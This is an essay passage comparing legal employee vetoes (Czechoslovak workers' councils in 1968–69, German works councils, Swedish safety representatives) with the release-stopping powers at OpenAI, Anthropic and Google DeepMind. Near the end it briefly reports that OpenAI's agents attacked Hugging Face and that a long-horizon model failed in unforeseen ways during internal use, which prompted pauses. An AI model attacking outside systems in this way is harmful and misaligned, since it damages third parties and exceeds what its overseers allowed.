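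On 24 October the government went further and issued a document, through Lubomír Štrougal, in which it called the councils a mere experiment and advised against founding more. Employees protested in factories across the country. The leaders of the national union waited until early November to confront Černík, who said it had all been a misunderstanding. He said the government had only meant to concentrate on a small sample of enterprises first, to learn how to extend the councils properly.

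This was the one clear case where pressure from workers made the government retreat. The councils could not defend themselves legally, but Černík could not ignore anger in so many large factories at once. He gave up very little, though, since he withdrew only the discouraging words and the councils still had no law protecting them.

### The Plzeň conference

Councils began to organise among themselves, with Škoda as their informal centre, and other enterprises asked Škoda for advice. On 9 and 10 January 1969, about 400 delegates met in Plzeň for a national conference. Eight councils organised it with the national union, a parliamentary committee and a branch of the Academy of Sciences.

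The delegates unanimously called self-management "an inalienable right of the socialist producer". They wanted councils in all enterprises, and they asked the government to pass the enterprise bill quickly and to reconsider the parts that left employees with a minority of seats. They also created a coordinating committee, with centres in Plzeň and Bratislava, to negotiate with the state and the unions.

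The speakers disagreed about how far the councils' role should extend. The economist Čestmír Kožušník assured the delegates that councils would become part of central economic management, not dismantle it. Rudolf Slánský Jr., from ČKD, wanted councils in the bodies above the enterprises too, where they could press their interests directly against the central authorities.

Slánský's practical argument was strong, because a council confined to its own enterprise could not influence the law its existence depended on. But the government feared a national network of councils with a claim to political power. Sommer writes that ministers began to worry about a rival they could not control, and that some council representatives openly encouraged them to see the councils that way. A national organisation might have protected the councils, but it also gave their opponents a reason to act.

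### Two versions of the enterprise bill

Both sides now hoped to get what they wanted from the enterprise bill. A draft had circulated among experts in August 1968, and parliament was going to pass it on 28 October, the anniversary of Czechoslovakia's founding. The invasion disrupted that timetable, and a second draft appeared in January 1969.

The bill divided enterprises into three types. About 90 percent would count as "social" enterprises, in which employees would elect four-fifths of the council from among themselves and outside experts would hold the other fifth. Employees would have only a third of the seats in "public" enterprises, such as the railways, the post office and hospitals, and in enterprises founded by other enterprises. Every enterprise with at least 20 employees would need a council by 31 October 1969.

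In a social enterprise, the council would have set development plans and the principles of economic policy, distributed the profit, approved the annual accounts, fixed the director's pay and decided whether to found new enterprises. It would also have appointed the director after an open competition. Directors would still have had a good deal of job security, with terms of at least five years and dismissal only on grounds set out in other laws.

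Historians disagree about whether the bill was a step forward. Dolack calls it "much watered-down" and says it would have left councils with fewer powers than they already had. Sommer, who read the draft in the party archive, thinks it strengthened them. The bill went well beyond the June guidelines, which had given councils no control over the general direction of the enterprise. A council like Avia's would have gained enormously. Škoda's council had little to gain, since it already had the final say on most of these matters, but Sommer notes that the bill let enterprises give their councils further powers. Dolack's description fits public enterprises best, because employees there would have been in the minority.

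On 1 January 1969 Czechoslovakia became a federation, with separate Czech and Slovak governments under a federal one. The new Czech government, led by Stanislav Rázl, produced a rival text. It presented this as a partial amendment, but it was in substance a new law. The text cut employees to a third of the seats on every council and let the director sit on it. The council would supply only a third of the committee that chose the director, and would be left with little more than an advisory role. The argument over which text to adopt took up most of the remaining time.

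The unions defended the original without much enthusiasm. A front-page commentary in *Práce* called it a minimum starting point. The unions wanted the preamble to declare self-management a principle of socialism, and wanted clearer limits on the state's power to intervene inside an enterprise. They also insisted that councils should not take over any existing union rights. In March 1969 a national union congress with 1,668 representatives criticised the bill on many points and asked the government to negotiate, but the government never did.

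Sommer attributes the bill's delay mainly to the invasion, the change to a federation and the Czech government's rival text. The dates do not really support blaming the unions for asking for more instead of accepting what was on offer. The unions also helped defeat the rival text. On 10 April 1969, one week before Dubček lost office, the government approved the original version and agreed to send it to the Federal Assembly, the new parliament.

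### How the councils ended

On 17 April 1969 Gustáv Husák replaced Dubček as first secretary. Husák had supported the reforms earlier, but under him the party began normalization, the restoration of orthodox Communist rule. The councils lost their remaining rights over the next 15 months.

The party leadership dealt with the bill first. It said that other laws had to come before it and put off the debate until they were ready, but did not reject the text. On 13 May the party's presidium told Černík and Alois Indra to assess the existing councils, and told the government to prevent new ones until it had settled the question for good.

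In June the Czech government also restricted existing councils. It refused to recognise any that employees had founded after 15 May, and it imposed uniform statutes under which councils formally remained but lost their decision rights and could only be consulted. The government did not need a vote in parliament, because the councils' rights rested on a government resolution and on the rules of each enterprise.

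For several months this made less difference than the government wanted, at least in some enterprises. Šlouf found that after April the councils increasingly depended on how much freedom the party branches in their enterprises could win for them. Many of those branches still had reformist leaders, who resisted the purges. These leaders took advantage of central officials' fear of mass protests around 21 August, the first anniversary of the invasion, which made the officials hesitate to provoke the big factories.

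After the anniversary, the reformists lost their protection. In the autumn of 1969 the party forced them out of their posts in the enterprises. The councils then had no political support left and dissolved themselves.

The Škoda council did so in November. Sommer dates its end to June in one passage, but the newspaper report he cites appeared on 13 November, and Dolack also gives November. In its closing statement, the council said the economic reform had been poorly thought out and had therefore let councils spring up uncontrolled and endanger the party's leading role. Ten months earlier, Škoda had hosted a conference that called self-management an inalienable right. It is hard to believe that the members had freely changed their minds, because they had just seen what happened to colleagues who held on to the old view.

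By the time the government formally banned the councils in July 1970, few were left. Party officials said in *Rudé právo* that most had broken up of their own accord by the previous autumn and that only about 12 had remained, nearly all inactive. Officials had an interest in making the councils' end look voluntary, but the number is consistent with what Šlouf found in company archives.

Towards the end of 1969 the party also purged several unions, including the metalworkers' union, which had made an agreement with protesting students to support the reforms and the councils. In May 1970 it removed the whole executive of the national union council and most of the council's other leaders. The chairman lost his post even though he had publicly condemned his own reformist past. Across the country the party expelled about 500,000 people, a third of its members, and many of them also lost their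 jobs.

### What brought the councils down

Foreign force was the main reason the councils lost their rights. Without the invasion, they would probably have had their law by the end of 1968. A party congress planned for September would have replaced most of the Central Committee, since by one estimate 90 percent of the delegates were reformers. The delegates met early, in a Prague factory two days after the invasion, but the party annulled the result under pressure from Moscow. The continued presence of Soviet troops also contributed to the removal of Smrkovský in the winter and of Dubček in April.

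Yet force explains the change of government better than it explains what happened to the councils. Dolack's list of the main concessions that Moscow extracted in August 1968 includes censorship and a ban on non-communist groups, but not workers' councils. Dolack treats the councils as a minor cause of the invasion, and Sommer does not count them among the causes. The councils multiplied for ten months while foreign troops were in the country. Czechoslovak officials, some of whom had disliked the councils from the start, discouraged them, rewrote their bill and cut their powers.

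Those officials also found new allies among the reformers. Kovanda (2018), in *Tchécoslovaquie (III). «Les conseils ouvriers tchécoslovaques (1968-1969)»*, a translation of a 1976 article, distinguishes reformers who wanted experts to run a more efficient economy from those who wanted mass participation. The invasion made a moderate, expert-led reform impossible, and from the summer of 1969 those who still held out for it sided with the victorious bureaucracy. They had supported the councils only as a way to free enterprises from the ministries, and only as long as that goal seemed within reach.

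The lack of a statute hurt the councils, mostly before Husák took over. Avia's council gave up its decision rights in advance because it was waiting for the law, and other enterprises put off founding councils. The lack of a statute also made the final steps easy, because the Czech government could reduce decision rights to advisory ones in June 1969 by administrative order, without debate or a vote.

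The councils' dependence on friendly party branches best explains when they collapsed. Many held on until the autumn and gave up when the local reformists fell. They should have collapsed in April or May if the change at the top had been enough, or in June if the loss of legal powers had been. Local party branches had helped to found many of the councils, and party members held about half of the seats. This made the councils stronger in good times, but it also allowed the party to bring them down through its own discipline, without confronting the employees who had elected them.

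The councils at Avia and Škoda suggest that a single council could not have saved itself by being bolder. Avia's council was certainly timid. It spent its two sessions in 1969 studying plans and waiting for parliament, and it left political campaigning to the union. Škoda's council claimed real powers, fought the party over appointments for months and led a national movement, but it also ended that year.

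Many enterprises acting boldly at once might have done more. The protests of October 1968 made Černík back down, and fear of unrest in August 1969 delayed the purges for a while. In both cases the threat of trouble in the factories protected the councils better than any rule did. But such a threat is hard to keep up. Dolack describes a series of popular actions after the invasion that failed to sustain broad support, and by then people had good reason to be afraid. Sommer says that the bureaucrats simply waited until they won.

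### Would an enacted bill have saved them?

If parliament had passed the bill on 28 October 1968, as planned, councils would have had a firm legal basis for almost six months before Husák came to power. Enterprises like Avia would have had no reason to wait, and most of the economy might have had councils by the spring. Abolishing them would then have required a public vote to strip several million employees of a legal right. Party leaders were cautious about the factories in the summer of 1969, so they might have hesitated to do this.

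If the bill had passed in April 1969, when the government finally approved it, the law would have been in force for only days or weeks before the leadership turned against it. Its deadline for setting up councils was 31 October, and by then the purge of the enterprises was under way.

Even the earlier date would probably not have been enough. A decree had not protected the works councils of 1945 from the Communist Party. By 1969 the same party controlled the government that would have had to apply the new law and the parliament that could repeal it. Neither Sommer nor Dolack mentions a court or another independent body to which a council could have appealed.

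The party could have controlled the councils without repealing any law, by replacing people. It did this in the unions, which were legal and survived after 1970 under new leaders. A council whose communist members took instructions from a purged party branch could have kept meeting, approving accounts and electing whichever director the branch preferred.

So the law would most likely have delayed the end of the councils and made abolishing them politically harder. It might also have led to a few cases in which a council said no to a director and both sides had to abide by the decision, which never happened in 1968–69. It would probably not have preserved the councils' independence, because the people they needed to restrain could still have decided who sat on them.

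## Employee vetoes fixed in law: German works councils and Swedish safety representatives

Employees in Germany and Sweden have vetoes fixed in law, which the Czechoslovak councils were still waiting for when they collapsed. A German works council can stop an employer from introducing certain technology until the two sides agree or a neutral board rules. A Swedish safety representative can stop dangerous work immediately. Both rights have applied to private employers for decades, though many of those employers would rather not have them. The rights may have lasted partly because neither covers what a firm sells.

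### What a German employer cannot do alone

Employees can elect a works council in any German establishment with at least five staff. On many subjects the council has only a right to information or consultation. But section 87 of the Works Constitution Act (English text, Federal Ministry of Justice) lists 14 matters on which the employer needs the council's agreement, unless a law or a collective agreement already settles them. These matters include daily working hours, overtime, leave schedules, bonus rates, accident prevention and rules of conduct.

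For AI, the most important item on the list is the introduction of "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". This clause dates from the early 1970s. The Federal Labour Court has since extended it to any device suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* Courts have applied it to an Outlook calendar and an Excel spreadsheet, according to Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms. The clause therefore probably covers almost any AI tool that staff use through individual accounts, because the tool can record what each person asks.

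If the two sides cannot agree on a listed matter, either can take it to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The board's ruling then takes the place of an agreement.

### From notice to ruling

Suppose a company with 800 employees wants to give its customer service staff an AI assistant that drafts replies and scores how well each person handles a call. Management has to tell the works council about the tool during planning, hand over the relevant documents and discuss how the tool will change people's work. The council can call in an expert. It usually has to show that it needs one, but the Act presumes the need when the council has to assess AI. The employer pays for the expert, as the law firm Covington notes in *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation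 Projects* (2026).

The two sides then negotiate. Brenscheidt (2026), in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany*, a guide for HR directors, advises employers to put in writing what performance data a tool keeps, for how long, who can see it and what nobody may use it for. In this case they might agree that the assistant can draft replies but cannot score individuals. Once they sign, the agreement binds the employer directly. Either side can normally cancel it with three months' notice, but on section 87 matters its terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

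If the talks fail, the conciliation board meets. Suppose each side has appointed three members. The chair stays out of the first vote, which ends three to three. After more discussion they vote again with the chair, who can break the tie. Neither side can block a ruling by staying away, because the members who attend can decide alone. The loser has two weeks to challenge the ruling in the labour court, and can argue only that the board exceeded its powers.

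Brenscheidt calls codetermination a veto, and it is one in the sense that the employer cannot proceed alone. But if the company convinces the chair that scoring is justified, it gets its scores, perhaps with conditions. The council can be sure only that the tool stays off until someone independent has heard its objections.

The company might also launch the assistant without waiting, in which case the council could ask a labour court for a preliminary injunction. Covington says a court can stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use, and may find that employees did not have to follow instructions based on it. Courts enforce the right even when the employer has a good purpose. The IOE, an international employers' organisation, reports a case in which a company filmed its staff to check that they kept their distance during the Covid pandemic. The court found that the company had violated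 the works council's codetermination rights. The council depends on the courts to enforce these rights because it may not call a strike.

### What the firm sells is not on the list

Section 87 deals with how employees work and how the employer pays them. It does not cover what the company makes, whether a product is safe for customers or when it goes on sale. The Act does let a works council propose changes to the production and investment plan to protect jobs. The employer must discuss these proposals and, in an establishment with more than 100 employees, explain any rejection in writing. After that the employer can go ahead with its plan, much as the director of Avia could when its council objected.

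At an AI lab, the works council would therefore have no right to decide on a release to customers, but it would have some indirect leverage. Management would need the council's agreement to have staff work longer hours in the weeks before a launch, or to give them an internal version of the model that logged their activity. In a deadlock, however, the conciliation board has to consider the interests of the establishment and the employees concerned, and the Act does not mention the public. A council that feared an internal model might harm outsiders would have to win its case on privacy or working conditions.

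Management could voluntarily sign a works agreement that gave the council a veto over releases. It is doubtful whether such an agreement could cover the sale of a product. Even if it could, management could normally end it with three months' notice. The veto would then lapse, because the terms of a works agreement remain in force after it ends only on matters where the conciliation board could have imposed them.

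### Seats on the supervisory board

Employees of larger German companies also have representatives on the supervisory board, where they deal with the subjects that section 87 leaves out. This board appoints and dismisses the executives and sets their pay, and many companies require its approval for investments above a certain size (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining 2019, *Labor in the Boardroom*). The Czechoslovak reformers' middle model gave councils roughly the same powers, but without the say over investment.

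Employees elect a third of the board in companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half of it in larger ones, where the chair's casting vote normally breaks ties in the shareholders' favour. If all ten employee representatives on a board of 20 voted against releasing a model, the chair could still push the release through. The ten might not vote together, since at least one represents the managerial staff. The law provides for full parity only in coal, steel and mining companies with more than 1,000 employees, where it has applied since 1951.

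Employee representatives may achieve more than formal votes show. Most supervisory board decisions are reportedly unanimous, and shareholder representatives may make concessions before a vote to avoid an open split. Board members also see information that a works council might not get, and many employee representatives sit on both bodies. A board seat could therefore help staff learn about a danger, but it would not let them stop a release.

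### What codetermination does to firms

Economists have long disagreed about whether such rights damage companies. In 1979 Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued that employees with a share of control would use it to raise their own pay once an investment had succeeded. They expected investors to foresee this and put their money elsewhere, leaving everyone poorer.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining tested this prediction using a German reform of August 1994. Until then, almost all German stock corporations, whatever their size, had to reserve a third of their supervisory board seats for employees. The reform abolished this duty for new corporations with up to 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. The economists compared corporations founded within a two-year window around the reform, since those founded shortly before it had to keep their employee representatives, while similar ones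 founded shortly afterwards had none. They checked the result against limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, and against made-up reform dates.

They found no sign that investors withdrew. Corporations with employee representatives had more fixed capital, and their value added per worker was 2 to 8 percent higher. The estimated effect on wages was an increase of 0.4 to 2.3 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, and the simpler comparisons ruled out an increase above 4 percent. Labour's share of income was about three percentage points lower, though this too could be chance. Profitability, revenue and employment did not measurably fall.

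The study is convincing about the effect of giving employees a minority of board seats, mostly in small companies. Fewer than a tenth of the corporations grew past 500 employees. The shareholders on these boards could always outvote the employees, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when employees can block a decision.

Wider reviews reach similar conclusions. In *What Does Codetermination Do?*, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021) reviewed the best studies of worker representation on boards and works councils and found zero or very small effects on firms and workers. They also compared Western European countries before and after codetermination laws passed between the 1960s and the 2010s. They found no noticeable change in wages, productivity, investment, inequality or strikes, but warn that the small number of countries makes these estimates imprecise. Their later version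 (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) is slightly more favourable and allows for possible moderate gains in productivity, wages and job stability.

One of their explanations is that the laws give employees little authority. In surveys and interviews, employee representatives say they have little influence except over immediate working conditions. Another is that companies in these countries already consult their staff informally, whether or not the law requires it. Both explanations limit what an AI lab can infer from the research. Codetermination may cost companies little because it is weak, and a veto that could hold back a lab's main product for months would be much stronger. It would also operate in an industry, and often a country, where companies consult their staff less.

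### The complaint about delay

Employers in Germany complain more about the time codetermination takes than about its cost. Brenscheidt argues that companies deploy AI faster than they can negotiate over it with works councils. A company may have to negotiate about data protection, training and performance reviews at the same time, and without a rule for minor updates, the talks could reopen whenever a model is retrained. The law firm Luther goes further and accuses some works councils of obstructing on principle, with no real concern for the employees or the company. The court rulings on calendars and spreadsheets give this complaint some force, because a right that covers nearly all office software creates many opportunities for delay.

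Works councils have a good reason to insist on talks before a launch. The metalworkers' union IG Metall says that surveillance is what employees fear most about digital assistants, and wants councils to rule it out from the start. Protecting people's privacy is much harder after a tool has collected a year of their data. Employers also cause some of the delay themselves. Brenscheidt, who writes for their side, admits that councils depend on what employers choose to disclose and often get only vague descriptions. Companies report shorter negotiations when they brief the council before they have a specific system to introduce.

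The complaint has reached the government. According to Covington, as of July 2026 the governing coalition wanted to make it easier and faster to introduce AI at work while respecting codetermination, and expected employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. The unions will therefore help write any change, a role the Czechoslovak unions did not get when they asked to negotiate over the enterprise bill.

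### Stopping work in Sweden

Sweden's right to stop work is faster and much narrower. Workplaces with at least five employees have one or more safety representatives. The local union usually appoints them, normally for three years, but employees choose them directly where no union has a collective agreement with the employer. Under the Work Environment Act of 1977, a single representative can halt work in progress that poses an immediate and serious danger to someone's life or health. The national inspectorate, Arbetsmiljöverket, sets out the procedure in *Suspension of work by safety representatives*.

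Suppose a care home resident has attacked two members of staff, and the manager sends a third in alone. The safety representative tells the manager that the work must stop and writes down the reason. If the manager agrees that the danger is immediate and serious, they look for a solution together without having to contact the inspectorate, and work resumes when the representative accepts that it is safe. If the manager disagrees, the employer is responsible for calling an inspector, who normally visits the same or the next day and sometimes decides by telephone. The inspector either prohibits the work or lets it resume immediately. Either side can appeal to an administrative court within three weeks.

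A mistaken stop therefore usually loses the employer a day or two of work. The Act frees representatives from legal liability for any damage a stop causes, a rule that the paper workers' union reprints on its form for ordering one, *Skyddsombudsstopp enligt 6 kap 7 § arbetsmiljölagen* (2024). Without this rule, few people would dare to halt a paper machine, since a wrong decision could ruin them.

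The inspectorate's annual report for 2025 shows how often employers disputed a stop:

| Year | Disputed stops referred to the inspectorate | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103 | 62 |
| 2022 | 103 | 47 |
| 2023 | 90 | 39 |
| 2024 | 76 | 31 |
| 2025 | 112 | 51 |

These figures leave out stops that employers accept, so the total must be higher. Health and social care accounted for 36 of the 112 cases in 2025 and education for 19. The most common reasons were threats and violence, and poor indoor conditions. There seems to be no published figure for how many stops the inspectors upheld. Such a figure would also leave out many disputes, because Arbetsmiljöverket says it often gets the two sides to find a solution themselves and then makes no ruling.

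These numbers are small for a country with about 96,000 safety representatives, a total given in Arbetsmiljöverket's *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024), a report on how to recruit more of them. In 2025 there was roughly one disputed stop for every 860 representatives. This is some evidence that employees who can stop work won't do so all the time, but it might also mean that some are too afraid to use the right. In focus groups for the same report, union participants said that fear of falling out with the boss deters people from becoming representatives, and that people in insecure jobs worry about losing them.

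A safety representative at a Swedish AI lab could not use this right to stop a release. The danger has to be immediate, and the law protects people at work, including hired staff. The risk that a model will help a stranger commit a crime months later would not qualify.

### Why these rights have lasted

These rights rest on statute, so neither an employer nor a government can cancel them on its own, but parliament can still reduce them. The German reform of 1994 denied board seats to employees of future companies, who could not yet protest, and left existing boards alone. When shareholders of older companies sued to remove their employee representatives, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the rule. Existing rights therefore proved safer than future ones, though the number of older companies can only fall.

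The narrow scope of these rights has probably also protected them. A dispute over call scores or a violent resident rarely threatens a company's survival, so employers have less reason to spend money and political effort on abolishing the right. A veto over releases would apply to the decision that matters most to a lab's revenue, so its opponents would have far more to gain from removing it.

Employers can also tolerate a veto more easily when somebody neutral can lift it. The chair of a German conciliation board and the Swedish inspector give an employer with a good case a lawful way to proceed, which makes it less tempting to defy the employees or evade the rules. Until they rule, the tool stays off or the work stays stopped, so the employer has an interest in a quick ruling. But an inspector who can judge a broken guard rail in an afternoon might need weeks to judge whether a model is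 dangerous.

The law also protects the people who use these rights. German employers may not disadvantage works council members because of their office, including in their careers. To dismiss a member for serious misconduct, an employer needs the council's consent or a court order in its place. *Section 10 of The Swedish Work Environment Act* bars employers from hindering safety representatives in their duties. The Swedish focus groups suggest that such rules do not remove the fear of a hostile boss. However, the rules make it harder to defeat a veto by removing the person who cast it, which is how the Communist Party finished off the councils in 1969.

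All these protections rely on courts and inspectors independent of the employer, and on a government that lets them do their work. Germany's first works council law, passed in 1920, lasted until 1934, when the Nazi government abolished the councils. The present rights have withstood pressure from employers and the occasional unfriendly reform, but they have not faced a government determined to destroy them.

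## Who can stop a model release at a leading AI lab today

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, senior managers decide whether to release a model. Employees test it and give advice, and at OpenAI and Anthropic a body outside management can sometimes intervene. None of the labs' published policies gives ordinary technical staff the right to decide on releases. German and Swedish employees have their vetoes by law, but most of the labs' arrangements are set by company policies, which the labs have rewritten repeatedly since 2023.

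### OpenAI: a board committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers the most severe risks from its models and sets two capability thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development.

In the first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Preparedness team tested new models for abilities such as breaking into well-protected computer networks. It reported to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the later version, the group recommends safeguards but has no veto, because OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. According to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary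 commitments* (2025), the committee can delay a release for as long as safety concerns remain.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, attached conditions to the change. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety matters, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

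This is the clearest safety veto at any of the three labs. It applies directly to releases, and management cannot withdraw it by editing a policy. The conditions could still change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. Investors would not need a vote to put pressure on the committee, because they could offer less money for a company with such a committee.

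### Anthropic: two executives and a trust

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. They ask colleagues, and usually outsiders, to look for weaknesses in it. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the release plans that depend on it can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders whose main job is to choose directors.

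The board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report if the two executives' case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already create much of the danger. This gives each body a veto where a lab is most likely to deceive itself, because a lab can nearly always find a rival to cite.

The veto has gaps, though. The policy does not name anyone to decide how heavily the case relies on rivals. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report only every three to six months. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not expressly require the board or the Trust to approve that analysis.

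The Trust's greater power is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company filed before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, under rules meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. The Czechoslovak reformers' middle model gave councils a similar power, with the same weakness. The trustees could replace directors who supported a reckless release, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive, but by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

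The power is also weaker when the Trust leaves seats empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in October 2026, before the share sale. The Trust could fill four of them but had filled only three, and Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Amodei would have decided.

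Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders gets 50.1 percent of the votes on almost everything shareholders decide. Members of the public who buy shares divide the other 49.9 percent, and business partners such as Amazon and Google hold stock without votes. Investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, whether the founders make a costly safety decision or ignore a danger.

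It is less clear whether investors could get rid of the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it on terms Anthropic had not published. Fortune also reported that a supermajority of investors could end it. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that the power must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October 2026. The founders might now be able to block such a vote, but only if their special share counts in it.

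Anthropic will need investors' goodwill. *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (Irish Times, 2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the public market asking shareholders to be patient while it burns billions of dollars. A long delay to a major model would test that patience.

### Google DeepMind: review inside the company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company with no nonprofit or trust above it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of capability at which a model could cause severe harm. When a model reaches one of these levels, staff prepare safeguards and a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. According to ConductAtlas' policy-tracking page *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the "appropriate corporate governance body" must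 approve the safety case before general release. That wording leaves Google free to choose the body.

According to Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google also has an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members. Google describes the council as a complement to the launch reviews and does not say that it can block a release.

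*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review of the framework, welcomes several improvements but calls the new governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders. An internal forum can be strict, and its members may know the model well, but they work for the company that wants to sell it, and nobody outside can check how often they refuse a release.

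The six questions from the beginning give these answers:

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the right come from? | Company policy, plus the conditions set by two attorneys general | Company policy; the Trust's power over directors comes from the charter | Company policy |
| What does it cover? | Releases, and development of "Critical" models | Development, internal use and release, mostly through periodic reports | Model launches; the safety case is for general release |
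| Who can trigger a stop? | Leadership or the board's committee | The chief executive and the responsible officer; in some cases the board or the Trust | The Launch Review forum |
| What happens if someone ignores it? | The attorneys general could act on a breach of their conditions | An internal investigation, with notice to the board if the breach is serious | Little that outsiders can see |
| Who can replace the holders? | The nonprofit's board | Trustees choose their successors and most directors | Google and Alphabet |
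| Who controls the information? | Management, which runs the tests | Management, but the board, the Trust and at least 200 staff get full reports | Management |

The law adds some enforcement, since California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks the safety framework it has published under the Act. But OpenAI and Anthropic both address the Act in documents separate from their main policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) noted that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. A state official might therefore be unable to enforce the promises that matter most.

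### When a lab has held a model back

The best-documented stops are recent and come from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed, during limited use by staff, in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. A veto that covered only sales to customers would not have applied to this internal use.

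A larger pause followed in August. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on 7 August OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and TechSpot reported that the company had slowed Astra's release.

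Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had made them more urgent. OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to pause at the "Critical" threshold, so a voluntary rule seems to have worked at considerable cost to the company. But the announcement mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's committee, so outsiders cannot tell whether either of them insisted on the pause or management chose it.

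There is also evidence of haste. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week for safety checks on a major model, much less than for earlier releases. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI said it still used human testers but had built automated tests that could keep up with faster releases. That may be true of known dangers, but OpenAI's tests did not catch the failures of July 2026.

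Anthropic reported smaller lapses in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others, and it judged that the risk had been minimal. It described a harder problem in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This reliance on judgement makes it more important who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold.

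There seems to be no public record of a board, trust or committee at any of the three labs blocking a release that management wanted. As with the Czechoslovak councils' investment veto, the lack of a record has several possible explanations, but it means nobody outside the labs has seen one of these vetoes work against a determined chief executive.

### How the conditions for stopping have changed

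Anthropic has loosened its conditions the most. Until February 2026, it was committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It now has to delay in only two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

- If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors, it must delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead.
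- If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The policy does not require a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to release would be greatest. The board and the Trust would probably have to approve a decision not to delay, because it would rest on a comparison with the rival. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as it made explicit in April 2026.

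Anthropic argues that a lab that pauses alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. But every lab can make this argument at the same time, since they are all rivals.

Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report in November that Anthropic had activated part of its safety policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The policy's current text would not oblige Anthropic to stop solely because a model was highly capable.

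Some earlier changes also loosened the rules. After missing its three-month deadline for tests, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may well be an improvement, but a German employer that breaks a works agreement cannot then rewrite it alone.

Other changes strengthened oversight. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Overall, Anthropic has given outsiders a better view of its decisions but has reduced the number of cases in which it must stop.

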